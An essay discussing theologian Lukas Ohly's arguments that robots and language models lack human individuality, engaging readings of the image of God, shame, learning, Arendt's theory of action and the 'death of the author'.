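# Lukas Ohly on humans, robots and the image of God

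## Ohly's work and the ideas it draws on

Lukas Ohly is a German Protestant pastor and theologian who teaches systematic theology and the philosophy of religion at Goethe University Frankfurt. Since the 2010s he has also worked on robots and artificial intelligence (AI). This work belongs to theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is before God. Christian accounts of this usually start from Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes human beings in his own image. Theologians call the teaching based on these verses the image of God (*imago Dei*). The verses do not explain what the image is, and for centuries most interpreters looked for it in something that humans have and animals lack. Machines that reason and hold conversations now complicate that search.

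### From medical ethics to language models

Ohly has been a pastor of the Evangelical Church of Kurhessen-Waldeck, a regional church based in Kassel, since 2000, and an adjunct professor in Frankfurt since 2013. (The German title, *außerplanmäßiger Professor* or apl. Prof., goes to qualified university teachers who do not hold a chair.) He worked on medical ethics well before he turned to robots. His doctoral thesis, published as a book in 2002, dealt with euthanasia and human dignity. His habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors, dealt with germline therapy and reproductive cloning. IxTheo's library record *Ohly, Lukas 1969-* lists both under medical ethics and bioethics. The subtitle of the habilitation mentions the human body and becoming a self, so Ohly was already asking what happens when people design other people.

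In 2015 he tied these interests to doctrine in *Schöpfungstheologie und Schöpfungsethik im biotechnologischen Zeitalter* ("Theology and Ethics of Creation in the Biotechnological Age"), a book he still cites. He had taught a seminar on living with robots and being controlled by them in summer 2014. His first book on robots and AI, *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), is 165 pages long. The library catalogue lists it under "robot" together with "subject" in the philosophical sense of someone who has experiences and acts. In the summer it came out, he lectured on the ethics of AI and robotics and ran a seminar called "Persons, Animals, Computers", which he later repeated in Cologne and again in Frankfurt.

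OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From April to December 2023, Ohly and the theologian Gerhard Schreiber led a project on AI text generators for ZEVEDI, a network for responsible digitalisation in the state of Hesse. They edited a large collection of essays, *KI:Text*, which appeared in 2024. Ohly also published two books that year. *Ethik für ChatGPT* is about what AI can do and what it should do. *Gottesphänomene* ("Phenomena of God") develops a philosophy of religion in debate with Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. Arendt's work connects the two books. Ohly had used it in 2023 to mark the limits of what people can produce digitally, and in 2024 he wrote an article that relates her theory of action to generative AI. In summer 2025 he gave a lecture course titled "Was bleibt vom Menschen?" ("What Remains of the Human Being?").

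A chapter on ChatGPT and the "death of the author" followed in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, edited by Holischka, Kreisbeck and colleagues (2026). The volume originated in a lecture series at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in the winter when ChatGPT came out. The chapter is a good short example of how Ohly works and comes up again below in the discussion of his method.

### Three readings of the image of God

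The systematic theologian Christiane Tietz (2009), in *Was ist der Mensch?*, sorts present-day uses of the image of God into three basic concepts, which treat the image as a capacity, a task, or a relationship.

Tietz traces the capacity reading, the one most people would guess, to a translation. The Hebrew text describes the human being as something like a statue of God, which represents God to the rest of the world. The Greek translators wrote instead that God made human beings "after" his image, which suggested a likeness in what humans are. Some interpreters found this likeness in upright posture, but more found it in reason and will. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, Lumbreras (2022) gives the classic examples of Augustine, who saw the image in memory, intellect and will, a threefold mind that mirrors the Trinity, and Thomas Aquinas, who saw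 it in our intellectual nature. Few theologians still hold this reading, according to Dorobantu (2022) in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Biologists have found most of the supposedly unique human capacities, at least in part, in other animals, and since Darwin it has been hard to treat humans as a separate order of being.

On the task reading, being the image of God means holding an office. Kings and pharaohs in the ancient Near East counted as images of a god because they ruled on that god's behalf. Genesis gives this office to every human being, along with responsibility for the animals. Tietz reports that scholars have come to regard this reading as the best fit for the Hebrew text, and the biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton has defended it in English.

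According to Lumbreras, the relationship reading has the strongest support in contemporary theology, and she connects it with the Swiss theologians Karl Barth and Emil Brunner. On this reading, human beings are the only creature that God made as a partner to address. The image may lie either in God's turning towards them, which does not depend on how they respond, or in their living rightly with God and one another. Tietz concludes from the second view that if only a person who truly loves is the image of God, then nobody is at present. The Reformers held that human beings had lost the whole image through sin, and Luther preached that the sinner is the image of the devil.

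German churches appeal to the image of God in public debates, mostly on medicine and bioethics, to make the dignity of every human being plausible. Tietz asks which reading of the image can support that dignity. The capacity reading can lead people to conclude that those without the capacity lack the dignity, and she names the philosopher Peter Singer's concept of the person as a developed example of this danger. Theologians of disability have raised a similar objection to the task reading, as Lumbreras notes, because some people cannot carry out the task. Tietz's answer is that a commission stands even when the person who received it fails at it or cannot begin it, so the dignity lies in having been given the task. Her general rule is that once "image of God" describes something people are supposed to achieve, and may therefore fail to achieve, it no longer directly supports the dignity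 of all of them.

### A robot on a farm

Imagine a robot that runs a dairy farm. It works out why the milk yield has dropped and explains its reasoning. It decides on feed, grazing and calving. In the evening it talks with the old farmer about his day, and sometimes about his late wife.

If reason is the image of God, the robot seems to have a share in it. A defender of the capacity reading can reply that the robot only calculates, and that inner experience is what matters. Lumbreras makes this argument about present-day technology. She compares an AI system to a cockatoo whose owner has trained it to say "I missed you". The bird says the right words, but not because it missed anyone. She acknowledges a problem with this reply. Animals have inner experience too, so they would share in the image to some degree, and a graded image is dangerous once somebody applies it to humans. No one can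 look inside a robot to check whether it has such experience, either. It also seems tiresome to move the boundary each time a machine crosses it. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, an online essay from the Catholic monthly Herder Korrespondenz, rejects the whole search for a last ability to reserve for human beings.

The task reading is harder to defend if the robot manages the farm well, so that the cows are healthier than they were under the farmer and the soil is recovering. Dorobantu asks whether a robot that rules better than humans would be a better image of God, and he adds that humans have not set a high standard, given factory farming and global warming. He responds by enlarging the task. He agrees with the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae that humans have a priestly calling to raise the world towards union with God, and running a farm well does not amount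 to that. Tietz's point about the commission gives a shorter answer. A deputy does not become the office-holder by doing excellent work, and nothing in the robot's results shows that God appointed it. This protects the task reading, but only by making it depend less on what humans do and more on the fact that God called them.

The evening conversations affect the relationship reading differently depending on which version one holds. If the image lies in God's turning towards human beings, the robot's conversation, however good or clumsy, cannot show whether God has turned towards it. That makes this version very safe from challenge, but it also means that nobody could recognise the image by meeting someone. If the image shows in how people live with one another, the robot does matter, because the farmer may confide in it more than in his neighbours. Dorobantu thinks the relationship reading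 can remain tenable despite such machines, provided theologians stress authentic personal relationships and vulnerability. This answer depends on what "authentic" means, so somebody must say what the farmer has with a neighbour that he does not have with the robot. Ohly's descriptions of encounter bear on this question.

### Moral status and the phenomenological method

A being has moral status if others have duties to it for its own sake. Scratching a parked car wrongs its owner, while kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, even if the owner does not mind. Smashing the farm robot would wrong the farmer, and the dispute about the robot's moral status is over whether this would also wrong the robot. That question is separate from whether the robot bears the image of God, since on most views a dog has moral status without being the image of God. Ohly's seminar on persons, animals and computers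 was about the moral status of intelligent beings. In a 2014 article, he also wrote critically about grounding duties in the idea of "for its own sake", so he does not simply adopt the usual vocabulary.

His method is phenomenology, which describes how things appear in experience before explaining them. Suppose a woman hears someone call her name in a crowded street. An explanation would deal with sound waves, the ear and memory, but a phenomenologist begins with what the moment is like for her. She turns round before deciding to. The call stands out from the noise as meant for her, and she feels expected to answer, so even walking on would be a way of responding. This description would hold even if the voice turned out to come from a loudspeaker. Phenomenology can therefore describe the experience of being called accurately, but it needs help to settle whether there was a caller.

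Ohly's chapter in the Holischka and colleagues volume applies the method to reading. A student wants to know whether he is entitled to housing benefit. He can ask someone who knows, search the internet or ask a language model, and in the best case all three give the same correct answer and point to the same regulation. Ohly concludes that a machine's sentence can be valid. How a text came about does not determine whether it is valid, since a human adviser could not justify his answer by citing his brain states either. Validity arises between people when they ask for reasons and check them. Ohly disagrees here with Lumbreras, who wants to judge what lies behind a behaviour partly by how it came about.

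Ohly thinks a human adviser differs from a language model in making a claim. She asks others to recognise what she has said and shares responsibility with them for finding out whether it is valid. In his view, a language model does neither, because it has no personal identity and does not mean the words it produces. He considers the objection that this may be another appeal to the different inner workings of humans and machines. He replies that claims to validity call for a shared responsibility that the machine can neither demand nor take on. This reply depends on the premise about personal identity, for which the chapter refers back to *Ethik für ChatGPT* instead of arguing for it again. Better models would not refute the reply, because Ohly grants from the start that their answers may be correct.

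Ohly's next step is phenomenological. Readers know, or could know, that there is no person behind the machine's text, but they cannot read it as a text without taking it to mean something and feeling called on to check whether it is true. This attitude comes over them without their choosing it. Ohly calls such an occurrence a *Widerfahrnis*, from a German verb meaning "to befall". Readers must then work out together exactly what the text claims and whether the claim is right, which requires them to trust one another to read in earnest. The farmer's talks with his robot have a somewhat similar structure, since he can know what the robot is and still hear himself addressed.

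### The thesis and its three supports

Ohly's main thesis is that people encounter one another as individuals, as someone rather than merely something, and that robots and AI systems lack what marks a human being in such encounters. He argues that nobody can build it into them, because a person's individuality is something that happens to her and to the people she meets, not one of her properties. He calls this its event character (*Widerfahrnischarakter*).

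Unlike the capacity reading, Ohly's thesis does not depend on there being something machines cannot do, so a more capable machine does not by itself count against it. But he has to show that something which is not a property can be present in one case and absent in another. Those who identify the image of God with reason or language did not have this difficulty, because they could point to a performance and test for it.

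He draws on descriptions of how people experience each other, with shame and learning among his criteria. He also draws on an analysis of action and individuality taken from Arendt, and on the Christian doctrine of creation, within which he uses the image of God in his own way. It is partly open how closely these three kinds of support depend on one another. In a closing note to the 2026 chapter, Ohly writes that his argument has theological implications, since elsewhere, including in the 2015 book on creation, he has traced people's talk of God to the way events befall them. But he adds that the chapter's claim about texts stands whether or not a reader wants to describe it theologically.

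## Evidence from encounters: shame, learning and moral status

In *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), Ohly sets out to determine the moral status of robots and AI, starting from how people experience one another. According to the publisher's description, essential features of human encounters do not occur with robots. People cannot feel lasting shame before a robot, and a robot's ability to learn does not belong to any being that learns. The publisher presents these as theological criteria of human status, which nobody can replicate.

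Van Oorschot's (2023) survey of German-language theology, *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI*, quotes a statement from Ohly's book that we will not become creators of new subjects. She places Ohly among theologians who draw a categorical line between humans and machines, whereas philosophers of technology look more for differences of degree. Ohly draws the line at the event character of human life.

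### Caught in a lie

Suppose an elderly man has a care robot that reminds him to take his heart tablets. One evening he says he has taken them, and the robot replies that they are still in the box. His face grows hot and he begins to make an excuse. Then he realizes he is making excuses to a machine. He is irritated, mostly with himself, and by bedtime he has forgotten about it.

The next day he tells the same lie to the nurse who visits him, and she opens the box. She says, without anger, that she had believed him. His face grows hot again, but this time remembering what he is dealing with makes things worse, because she trusted him and now knows that he lied to her. He is awkward on her next visit and may want to apologise. Even if she changes jobs and he never sees her again, the memory can still make him wince years later.

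The robot also keeps a log, and the man may lie awake wondering whether his daughter will read it. That shame does last, but he feels it before his daughter, and the robot is only how she might find out.

The publisher's description gives Ohly's conclusion without the steps, so a reconstruction has to supply them. The argument from shame could run like this:

1. To be ashamed before another is to feel exposed to someone.
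2. Such shame can last only if one can go on taking the other to be someone after reflecting on what it is.
3. People who know what a robot is cannot go on taking it to be someone.
4. So people who know what a robot is cannot feel lasting shame before it.
5. Being someone before whom others can feel lasting shame is part of what marks a human being in encounters. Robots therefore lack part of what marks a human being.

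Ohly's idea of event character supplies the further premise needed to claim that nobody can build what machines lack. Engineers can give a machine a voice or a memory, but in his view being someone is not a property they could install.

### Why the shame has to last

The old man's blush in front of the robot would refute the argument if it did not include the word "lasting". The theologian Moos (2021), in *Digitaler Animismus*, helps explain why the word matters. In his view, people who chat with a machine either enjoy the thrill of pretending or mistake it for a subject, and the mistake ends as soon as they learn that they are talking to a bot. The old man fits neither description exactly. He knew all along what the robot was and blushed anyway, but the feeling passed once he thought about it.

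Shame is "lasting" if it could persist once the person has thought about who or what was there. The word cannot simply mean "long", since people often forget an embarrassment before a stranger on a train by the next station. The robot's memory does not make the man's shame lasting. The robot can store the lie for decades and bring it up every evening, but he will probably find this annoying or sinister.

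Ohly was interested in such experiences long before he wrote about robots. *Lebenslauf* (Ohly, 2025) lists a 2006 essay on the reality of the other person and of God in Jean-Paul Sartre and Emmanuel Levinas. In Sartre's best-known example, a man looking through a keyhole hears footsteps and is suddenly ashamed. Sartre thinks the man may go on feeling that somebody could see him even if nobody is there. The example suggests that the old man may blush in front of the robot because its remark sets off a shame he feels before people in general, much as a creaking floorboard can.

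Shame also has a long history in theology. In Genesis, Adam and Eve notice that they are naked after eating the forbidden fruit, and they hide from God. *Das Böse*, a volume from Ohly's own faculty edited by Schulz (2023), counts shame, evil and sacrifice as three core religious phenomena. But an atheist can feel the same shame as the old man in front of the nurse and can accept the description of it. The criteria become theological through the explanation of why nobody can build what robots lack. According to that explanation, human beings can make things but cannot create subjects, and someone who accepts the description of shame may still reject this.

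### Learning without a learner

Over several months the robot gets better at detecting when the man has skipped a dose. Its software has adjusted a large set of numbers so that its predictions fit his behaviour more closely. The manufacturer copies the new numbers to two thousand other robots overnight and a week later, because of a fault, deletes them from every robot. It is hard to say who learned something and then lost it. If the nurse learns to see through the man's evasions, she is clearly the one who has learned, and she can be pleased with herself or regret that it took her so long.

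Ohly's second criterion seems to rest on this difference. A being learns in the full sense only if learning changes it and its mistakes can matter to it. Engineers can describe everything that happens when a robot improves without mentioning such a being, so even impressive improvement gives no reason to think there is a learner.

In an essay that Kutz (2024) reviews in *Der Tragödie erster Teil?*, the Catholic theologian Katherine Schmidt argues that people unthinkingly apply words like "learn", "remember" and "act" to machines. Unless someone points out that these are metaphors, she argues, engineers and lay people deceive themselves about their own assumptions. This warning is useful, but it doesn't settle whether such words can apply literally to machines. "Computer" was once a job title, and people now use it literally for laptops.

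The copying in the example also does not settle whether a robot can be a being that learns. A manufacturer could build a robot that keeps its memories in one body for thirty years and is never copied. It would then be clear which machine had improved. Ohly would still have to deny that this machine is a being that learns, and he would need a reason other than the ease of copying. The description of his book does not give one. His later work on action and individuality is more likely to.

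Moos draws a practical consequence from a similar view. He imagines a self-driving car that changes its own settings as it learns, until it runs over people of one skin colour more readily than others. The programmer did not intend this and could not trace how it came about. Moos denies that this makes the car responsible. He looks at the traffic system that people have made and doubts that it should include cars that each learn separately. He also criticises Ohly's 2019 writing on self-driving cars, since he thinks their behaviour is never completely unpredictable, because people set the goals they optimise for.

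Shame may help to mark out human beings, but a lack of it cannot show that a creature has no moral status. Few people feel lasting shame before a dog, yet kicking a dog wrongs it. A dog also learns, and there is no doubt that the dog itself does the learning. To deny robots even the moral status of a dog, Ohly has to rely on learning, or on some other reason to think that there is nobody there to wrong.

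### What missing shame proves

People have often failed to feel shame before other people. Sébastien Longchamp, a servant of the eighteenth-century Marquise du Châtelet, recalled in his memoirs that she had him add hot water to her bath while she was naked in it. He looked away in embarrassment, and she scolded him because he might scald her. Her lack of shame reflected the rank she gave to servants and is not evidence about whether Longchamp was someone.

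Experiments with machines also show that what people believe about a machine can change how exposed they feel. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had a virtual human on a screen interview people about their health. They led some participants to believe that a person was operating it and others that it ran automatically. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

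Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn (2023), in *Robots Do Not Judge*, found that customers in embarrassing situations, such as getting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, felt less judged by a robot than by human staff. But they felt more judged by a very human-like robot than by one that looked like a machine, so the difference depends partly on the robot's design. Both studies fit Ohly's description of what people feel, but they dealt with embarrassment in the moment and did not test whether shame before a machine can last.

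Ohly could answer that the Marquise was wrong about Longchamp and would have felt differently if she had understood who he was. The man with the care robot, he could add, is right about the robot, and understanding it better only makes his shame fade faster. This distinction is fair, but it assumes we already know which of them is right. If we know on other grounds that a robot is not someone, the lack of shame adds little evidence, and if we don't, it may be a mistake like hers.

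A phenomenologist has a better answer, which is that we experience others as people from the start, in experiences such as shame. We do not first work out from evidence that our neighbours are people and then feel ashamed before them, so it is a mistake to treat shame as a symptom from which we infer a hidden mind. I find this convincing as an account of ordinary life, but it creates another problem for Ohly. If we find out who is someone through encounters, and people one day feel lasting shame before a machine while knowing exactly what it is, he cannot simply dismiss their experience.

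Moos accepts this consequence. He suggests shame as a kind of moral Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Moos writes that someone who is ashamed before an AI for the first time recognises it as an other under whose gaze he lives. He adds that if it ever became impossible to refuse machines this recognition, people would have to discuss such questions with them too. In 2021 he saw no sign of this happening. Moos treats shame as a test that machines have so far failed, while Ohly holds that no machine could pass it. Descriptions of experience support Moos's version, because they can show what people feel now but not what they could never feel. To show that no machine could ever pass the test, Ohly needs his arguments about action or creation.

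### Whether habits could change

Views about which beings have moral status have changed before. The philosopher Janina Sombetzki, following David Gunkel, recalls that René Descartes put animals and machines on the same level, and that in the twentieth century animals came to be placed above machines. Puzio (2023), in *Robot Theology*, argues that people accept religious robots because of ideas that vary with time and culture, not because of the technology itself. Moos cites the suggestion that people in Asia find relationships with robots less problematic because they regard other things besides humans and animals as having souls, but he leaves open whether these cultural differences really are as described.

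In her survey, van Oorschot finds that theologians' pictures of AI depend more on their own view of the human being than on current technology. She calls this a "mirror imaginary". Ohly's shame criterion is open to this criticism because it would apply in the same way to a simple robot from 2019 and a far more capable one today. Ohly can count that as an advantage, but it also means that almost nothing we could learn about a particular machine would be evidence against his view.

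That some people now turn to chatbots for company does not show that they feel shame before them. A girl may tell a chatbot what she would never tell a friend because she does not worry about being judged by it. If so, its appeal as a companion depends on the absence of shame that Ohly describes. Better evidence against him would be a girl who has lied to her chatbot and cannot bring herself to open it the next day, though she knows it is a machine and is not worried about who might read the conversation.

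### How to treat a robot

If robots have no moral status, nobody can wrong one. The old man owes his robot no apology for lying to it, and the manufacturer does not harm it by deleting what it has learned. In a fire, a rescuer should not weigh it against a person at all. Moos turns this into an ethical rule that people should always regard a technical system as a means and never as an end in itself. He adds a second rule, that dealings between people and machines must not degrade any human being.

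The second rule still allows many objections to how people use machines. Moos begins with a father who complained that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was teaching his daughter to give orders without saying please, and that she had started to treat the family the same way. He wanted a children's mode that responded only to "Alexa, please". On Moos's view, the girl owes Alexa no politeness, but her parents have good reason to care how she speaks to it. Universität Würzburg (2019) published a similar concern, that people who live with chatbots and humanoid servants may gradually lose the ability to treat real people considerately. One father's story is weak evidence for such an effect, and children also learn early that different rules apply to dolls and people.

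*Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen* discusses a more serious case than politeness, in which a sex robot says no and its user then "forces" it. It concludes that the robot is still not an object of morality, but that one can condemn the user for overriding a refusal, even a simulated one, and for practising behaviour that he may carry over to people. The first reason for condemning him holds even if he never treats people this way, because he is already acting out contempt for another person's will.

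Sven Nyholm, who teaches the ethics of AI in Munich, asks, in Kutz's summary, whether robots can have morally relevant properties or abilities, whether they can imitate or simulate them, and whether they can represent or symbolise them. Ohly's criteria apply mainly to the first question, and his answer is no. The care robot that seems disappointed in the old man imitates something morally relevant, which could mislead a confused patient even though the robot is not disappointed. The sex robot also symbolises a person who refuses, so what its user does to it can express something about such people. Ohly can therefore answer no to the first question and still accept strict limits on how people design and use robots. Nyholm refers the matter to theology because he suspects that it depends on what a human being is.

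A thing can also have value without having moral status. Someone who smashes the old man's robot for fun may destroy something worth keeping even if no victim suffers, just as someone who burns down an empty old house does.

Legal personhood raises a further problem. Moos mentions that the law may one day treat a self-driving car as an "e-person", and lawmakers could do the same with other machines. If the care robot gives the old man a double dose, a law that made the robot liable could leave the manufacturer and the care service with too little liability. This concern does not depend on Ohly's view of what a robot is, so it would apply even for people who are unsure whether a machine could be someone.

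The law already treats companies as persons without supposing that they have dignity, and Moos regards this limited legal use of the word as largely settled. Legal personhood can therefore be merely a device for assigning liability, and it is this use that could shield a robot's makers. But the law can also protect a being without making it responsible for anything, as it does when it gives babies rights or bans cruelty to animals. If a machine could ever be wronged, lawmakers could protect it in the same way and still hold its makers to account.

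## The argument from action: why a language model is not a someone

If a robot kept its memories in one body for thirty years, everyone would know which machine had improved. Ohly would still have to explain why the machine was not a someone who had learned. He gives a reason that does not depend on how people feel in a machine's company in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (2024), published in the Slovak philosophy journal *Filozofia*. The article deals mainly with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and takes its central idea from Hannah Arendt.

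In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt divides human activity into labour, work and action. People labour to stay alive, for instance by harvesting and cooking. In work, which Ohly usually calls production, they make lasting things such as tables and houses. They act when they begin something new together through speech, as free beings who differ from one another. Ohly suggests negotiations and strikes as examples of action, and Arendt includes forgiveness.

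Suppose two brothers have not spoken for ten years because they quarrelled over their father's will. One evening the younger one phones and says he would like to end the quarrel. Nothing in those ten years made the call inevitable, and after it the two can do things that were impossible the day before, such as spending Christmas together. He cannot make peace alone, because his brother has to respond, and no third person could do it for them.

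Arendt uses the word "plurality" for people living together as distinct individuals. She calls human beings themselves beginnings, because each arrives as someone new among people who are already there. Ohly points out that she is applying a theological idea, God's creation out of nothing, to human beings. A human beginning is more modest, though, because it needs other people to last.

### At the checkout

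Arendt writes that people act without the mediation of material things. This cannot be literally true, since the brothers need a telephone line and the air in their lungs, and Ohly raises this objection himself. He cites Jürgen Habermas and Hanna Pitkin for the related worry that such freedom would have nothing to do with the needs of people with bodies.

Ohly answers that action and production are different categories that can both apply to the same situation. The younger brother does not use his mouth as a tool for producing words. He hardly notices it unless something stops him from speaking, whereas a carpenter has to attend to the wood. Similarly, members of parliament act when they argue and vote about how to share out tax money, but the office that later calculates the sums does not act. The members may need ballot papers, but these add nothing to the authority of the result.

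The clearest example is a supermarket checkout. A machine can register the goods and take the money. A human cashier does the same, but she and the customer also recognise each other as free persons, which has nothing to do with the payment. A faster or friendlier machine would therefore come no closer to replacing that recognition. A customer who talks on the phone while he pays is rude because he is ignoring someone, and he could not be rude to a scanner in that way. He is therefore not a counterexample, although he may seem to recognise nobody.

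Ohly says something similar about slavery. Slave owners treated people as speaking tools, and in his view they could do so only by ignoring that these people already belonged to human plurality. That would also explain what the Marquise du Châtelet got wrong about her servant. But a person convinced that robots are someone could say the same about robots' owners, so Ohly's answer does not establish who belongs to plurality.

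The checkout example also makes Ohly's task harder. If people can act through sound waves and ballot papers, then circuits and calculations alone should not rule out that a machine acts. Ohly therefore needs reasons beyond the fact that a language model produces text to show that it cannot also act.

### Sharing an opinion

One of these reasons is that AI cannot share an opinion. Suppose residents are discussing whether to close their street to cars, and after an hour a woman says she is with those in favour. Ohly thinks nobody can decide alone to share an opinion, so she must already agree with the others by the time she joins them. Any justification she gives afterwards comes too late to have caused her agreement. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a doctor's remark about ambulances may well have changed her mind. Still, she cannot create a common opinion by herself.

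As evidence that a language model cannot take part in this, Ohly notes that ChatGPT responds to a request for its position by summarising opposing views and drawing a cautious conclusion, so readers on either side can use the text. This was true of many answers in 2024, but current chatbots will usually pick the better of two essays and defend the choice. They are more guarded about party politics, largely because their developers train them to be even-handed there, but a company could train a partisan chatbot.

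Ohly partly anticipates this objection. He mentions Delphi, a model that gives definite verdicts on moral questions, and replies that it reaches them by calculation rather than negotiation. If that is his real reason, his argument does not depend on the balanced style.

His chapter in the volume by Holischka and colleagues contains a better argument. He writes that a user cannot convince a text generator because it cannot fall silent in agreement. It answers every message until the user gives up, so it always has the last word. Chatbots withdraw claims when users give them good reasons, and sometimes when the reasons are bad. But if the woman at the meeting votes against the closure a week later, her neighbours can remind her of what she said and ask her to explain herself. A chatbot that agreed with them has made no commitment that anyone could hold it to. Developers can give it a longer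 memory, but remembering an agreement would not by itself commit the chatbot to it.

### A new algorithm

Ohly also argues that AI cannot begin anything, because whatever seems new in its output is an immediate effect of its training data and program. Mathematics now provides a hard test of this claim. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a long list of conditions can all hold at once, when each condition offers three simple alternatives. For example, a host planning a party might face conditions such as "Anna comes, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes". Many computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of guests, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

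*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core of a faster method without human input. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis because its exponent, the o(n) in the title, grows more slowly than the number of guests, *n*. "Seemingly new" is the wrong description of such a result, which also doesn't fit the picture of a tool that only adapts to its user.

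But Ohly adds that novelty in Arendt's sense belongs to an immediate social setting, and the algorithm does not count against that claim. When a man telephones his brother to make peace, the call begins something between them even though it is not original, whereas the algorithm is very original but by itself begins nothing between people. The algorithm would also be the same if a mathematician had found it, but a call from somebody else would not have reconciled the brothers. A mathematician who finds a proof alone in her study is not acting in Arendt's sense either.

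The result weakens the support Ohly draws from the machine's causes. It was easier to believe that training and a program rule out a real beginning when their output looked like rearranged quotations. The brother's call had causes too, perhaps an illness or a remark by his wife. Ohly says that people's prior assumptions do not determine whom they agree with, but he does not show this. His distinction between categories suggests that he does not need to, because an event could have causes and still be a beginning.

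Gerhard Schreiber, who edited the journal issue in which Ohly's article appeared, draws a different lesson from such machines. In *Brave New Bytes* (2024), he calls for a theory of agency that no longer centres on human beings and that treats human and machine capabilities as complementary. He is thinking of systems such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A car that brakes for a child has done something that matters, and a theory of agency should account for this, but it can do so without claiming that the car has made a promise or joined a strike.

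### One model, many users

Language models can now speak aloud, even in a voice copied from a real person, and speech is central to Arendt's idea of action. Ohly thinks this makes it unclear what speaking is. A listener knows in principle how a person differs from a machine but cannot be sure which is speaking in a given case. Ohly compares this with what Husserl called *epoché*, the suspension of judgement, except that here the listener must suspend it. People can also exploit the uncertainty. A politician recorded taking a bribe can claim that the voice is not his.

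Ohly then argues that a person who writes about the same matter on different occasions follows roughly the same line of thought, and that this identifies her as an individual. He uses the term self-differentiation for setting oneself apart from others in this way. He says a language model has the opposite function, because it should produce texts that are as human-like as possible.

Ohly argues that a chatbot's manner with a particular user results from use and is not the model itself. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may disagree, because it may have picked up her dry humour and ask after her dog. But the same model is earnest with her neighbour and never mentions dogs. Ohly calls these two manners virtual profiles. Since neither profile is the model, the model differs from itself across users, not from others.

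Teachers also behave differently with different classes, but a teacher who tells one class that the exam will be easy and another that it will be hard has to reconcile the two statements if a pupil confronts her with both. The two virtual profiles share no self that has to do this. Ohly's argument is persuasive as an account of chatbots that serve millions of people.

This argument does not apply to a robot with one body and one memory. Suppose a care robot runs its own model, which nobody else uses, and lives with the same man for thirty years. It has a single history, and what happens in one year affects what it does in the next, so nobody could say that it differs only from itself. Ohly can still say that the robot's peculiarities come from its use, but many of the man's peculiarities likewise come from his marriage.

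### Who somebody is

Ohly has a deeper argument, which does apply to this robot. Arendt observes that whenever we try to say *who* somebody is, our vocabulary leads us to say *what* he is. We list qualities that he shares with others and end up with a type. For example, a woman at her brother's funeral says that he was funny, stubborn and good with engines. All of this is true, but it is also true of other men, so she feels that she has not said who he was.

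Ohly concludes that individuality is not a quality, which is why he speaks of its event character. The parents of a newborn know almost nothing about what she is like, and she may look much like the baby in the next cot, but they would still be horrified if the hospital offered them the other baby instead. In Ohly's terms, she differs from everyone else from the beginning, before anyone can say how. A virtual profile, by contrast, consists only of its properties, even if they change during a conversation, so a complete list of them would describe it fully.

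This captures something that the capacity reading of the image of God misses. But two new screws from the same box are also distinct before anyone can find a difference between them, so Ohly has to rely on the claim that individuality *happens to* someone. The owner of the care robot may be unwilling to exchange it for an identical one, as some people are with an old car, but that doesn't settle whether anything happens to the robot itself. On Ohly's view, no list of the robot's properties could settle this, because individuality is not a property.

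Ohly considers the objection that people also become who they are by adapting to their surroundings. He replies that a child adapts in her own way only because she is already an individual. If she began as a blank for others to fill in, she would remain a product of her surroundings and never become herself. He presents this as a point of logic, not psychology, and says that personal individuality cannot be the effect of a causal process.

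Ohly's logic is less secure than he suggests. French grew out of Latin over centuries, and nobody thinks that some French had to be there at the start. He could answer that French is a what, not a who. But his critics doubt the claim that a who cannot develop from causes, and he cannot settle the matter by building that claim into the meaning of individuality.

His claim could mean that individuality has no causes. This would rule out robots, but it would also rule out children, who have a causal history too. Or it could mean that we could know all the causes and still not know who someone is. This reading fits his distinction between categories and lets a child be both the result of causes and someone, but it gives no reason why a robot could not be both as well.

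The same difficulty affects his discussion of models that talk to each other. If two chatbots conversed for a month and developed distinct manners, a critic might say that their surroundings had made them individuals, or that they must have been individuals from the start, as Ohly says of children. He replies that both suggestions judge the machines by their characteristics. He argues that one model could have produced the whole conversation by giving itself instructions, with the same processing, and that only human observers count two participants. But an observer who described the brothers' telephone call purely as signals passing in and out of brains would not find two persons in it either. Ohly would say that this description uses the wrong category for the brothers, so he needs to explain why the same category is right for the chatbots.

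He hints at one when he writes that the people around a child perceive that she sets herself apart, and that this forces them to recognise her. This observation is about encounters, so it has the same limit as the one about lasting shame.

### Texts without an author

If no one is behind a machine's text, it is unclear what its readers are dealing with. In *Ethik für ChatGPT*, Ohly denies that AI can read, understand or communicate. He imagines students having a language model take their exams and professors having one examine them, so that people exclude themselves from their own communication. In *KI:Text*, Schreiber and Ohly (2024) ask what we learn about texts if AI can generate them. Ohly's essay in that collection, "Als was Texte erscheinen" ("As What Texts Appear"), puts the question in terms of phenomenology. His later chapter on the death of the author gives the example of a reader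 looking at a row of letters. If she sees it as decoration, it makes no claim on her, but if she takes it for a code, she senses that it means something even if she cannot crack it.

The phrase "death of the author" comes from the French critic Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on its readers rather than on the author's intentions. Ohly finds several reasons for this view in Barthes. One is that the author as a lone genius is a modern idea. Anonymous editors compiled most biblical books, for example. Another is that no text is truly original, since writers only mix quotations. Ohly remarks that authors would then be language models themselves.

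Michel Foucault saw the author's name as a means of restricting what people can say. Critics of Freud, for instance, have to work within his basic principles when writing about him. Foucault hoped that people could escape such control by freely combining texts, and Ohly suspects he would have welcomed text generators. Ohly is more sceptical. Companies keep their algorithms and data secret, so a text can come to count as valid simply because a certain system produced it, and the system then takes over the role of the dead author.

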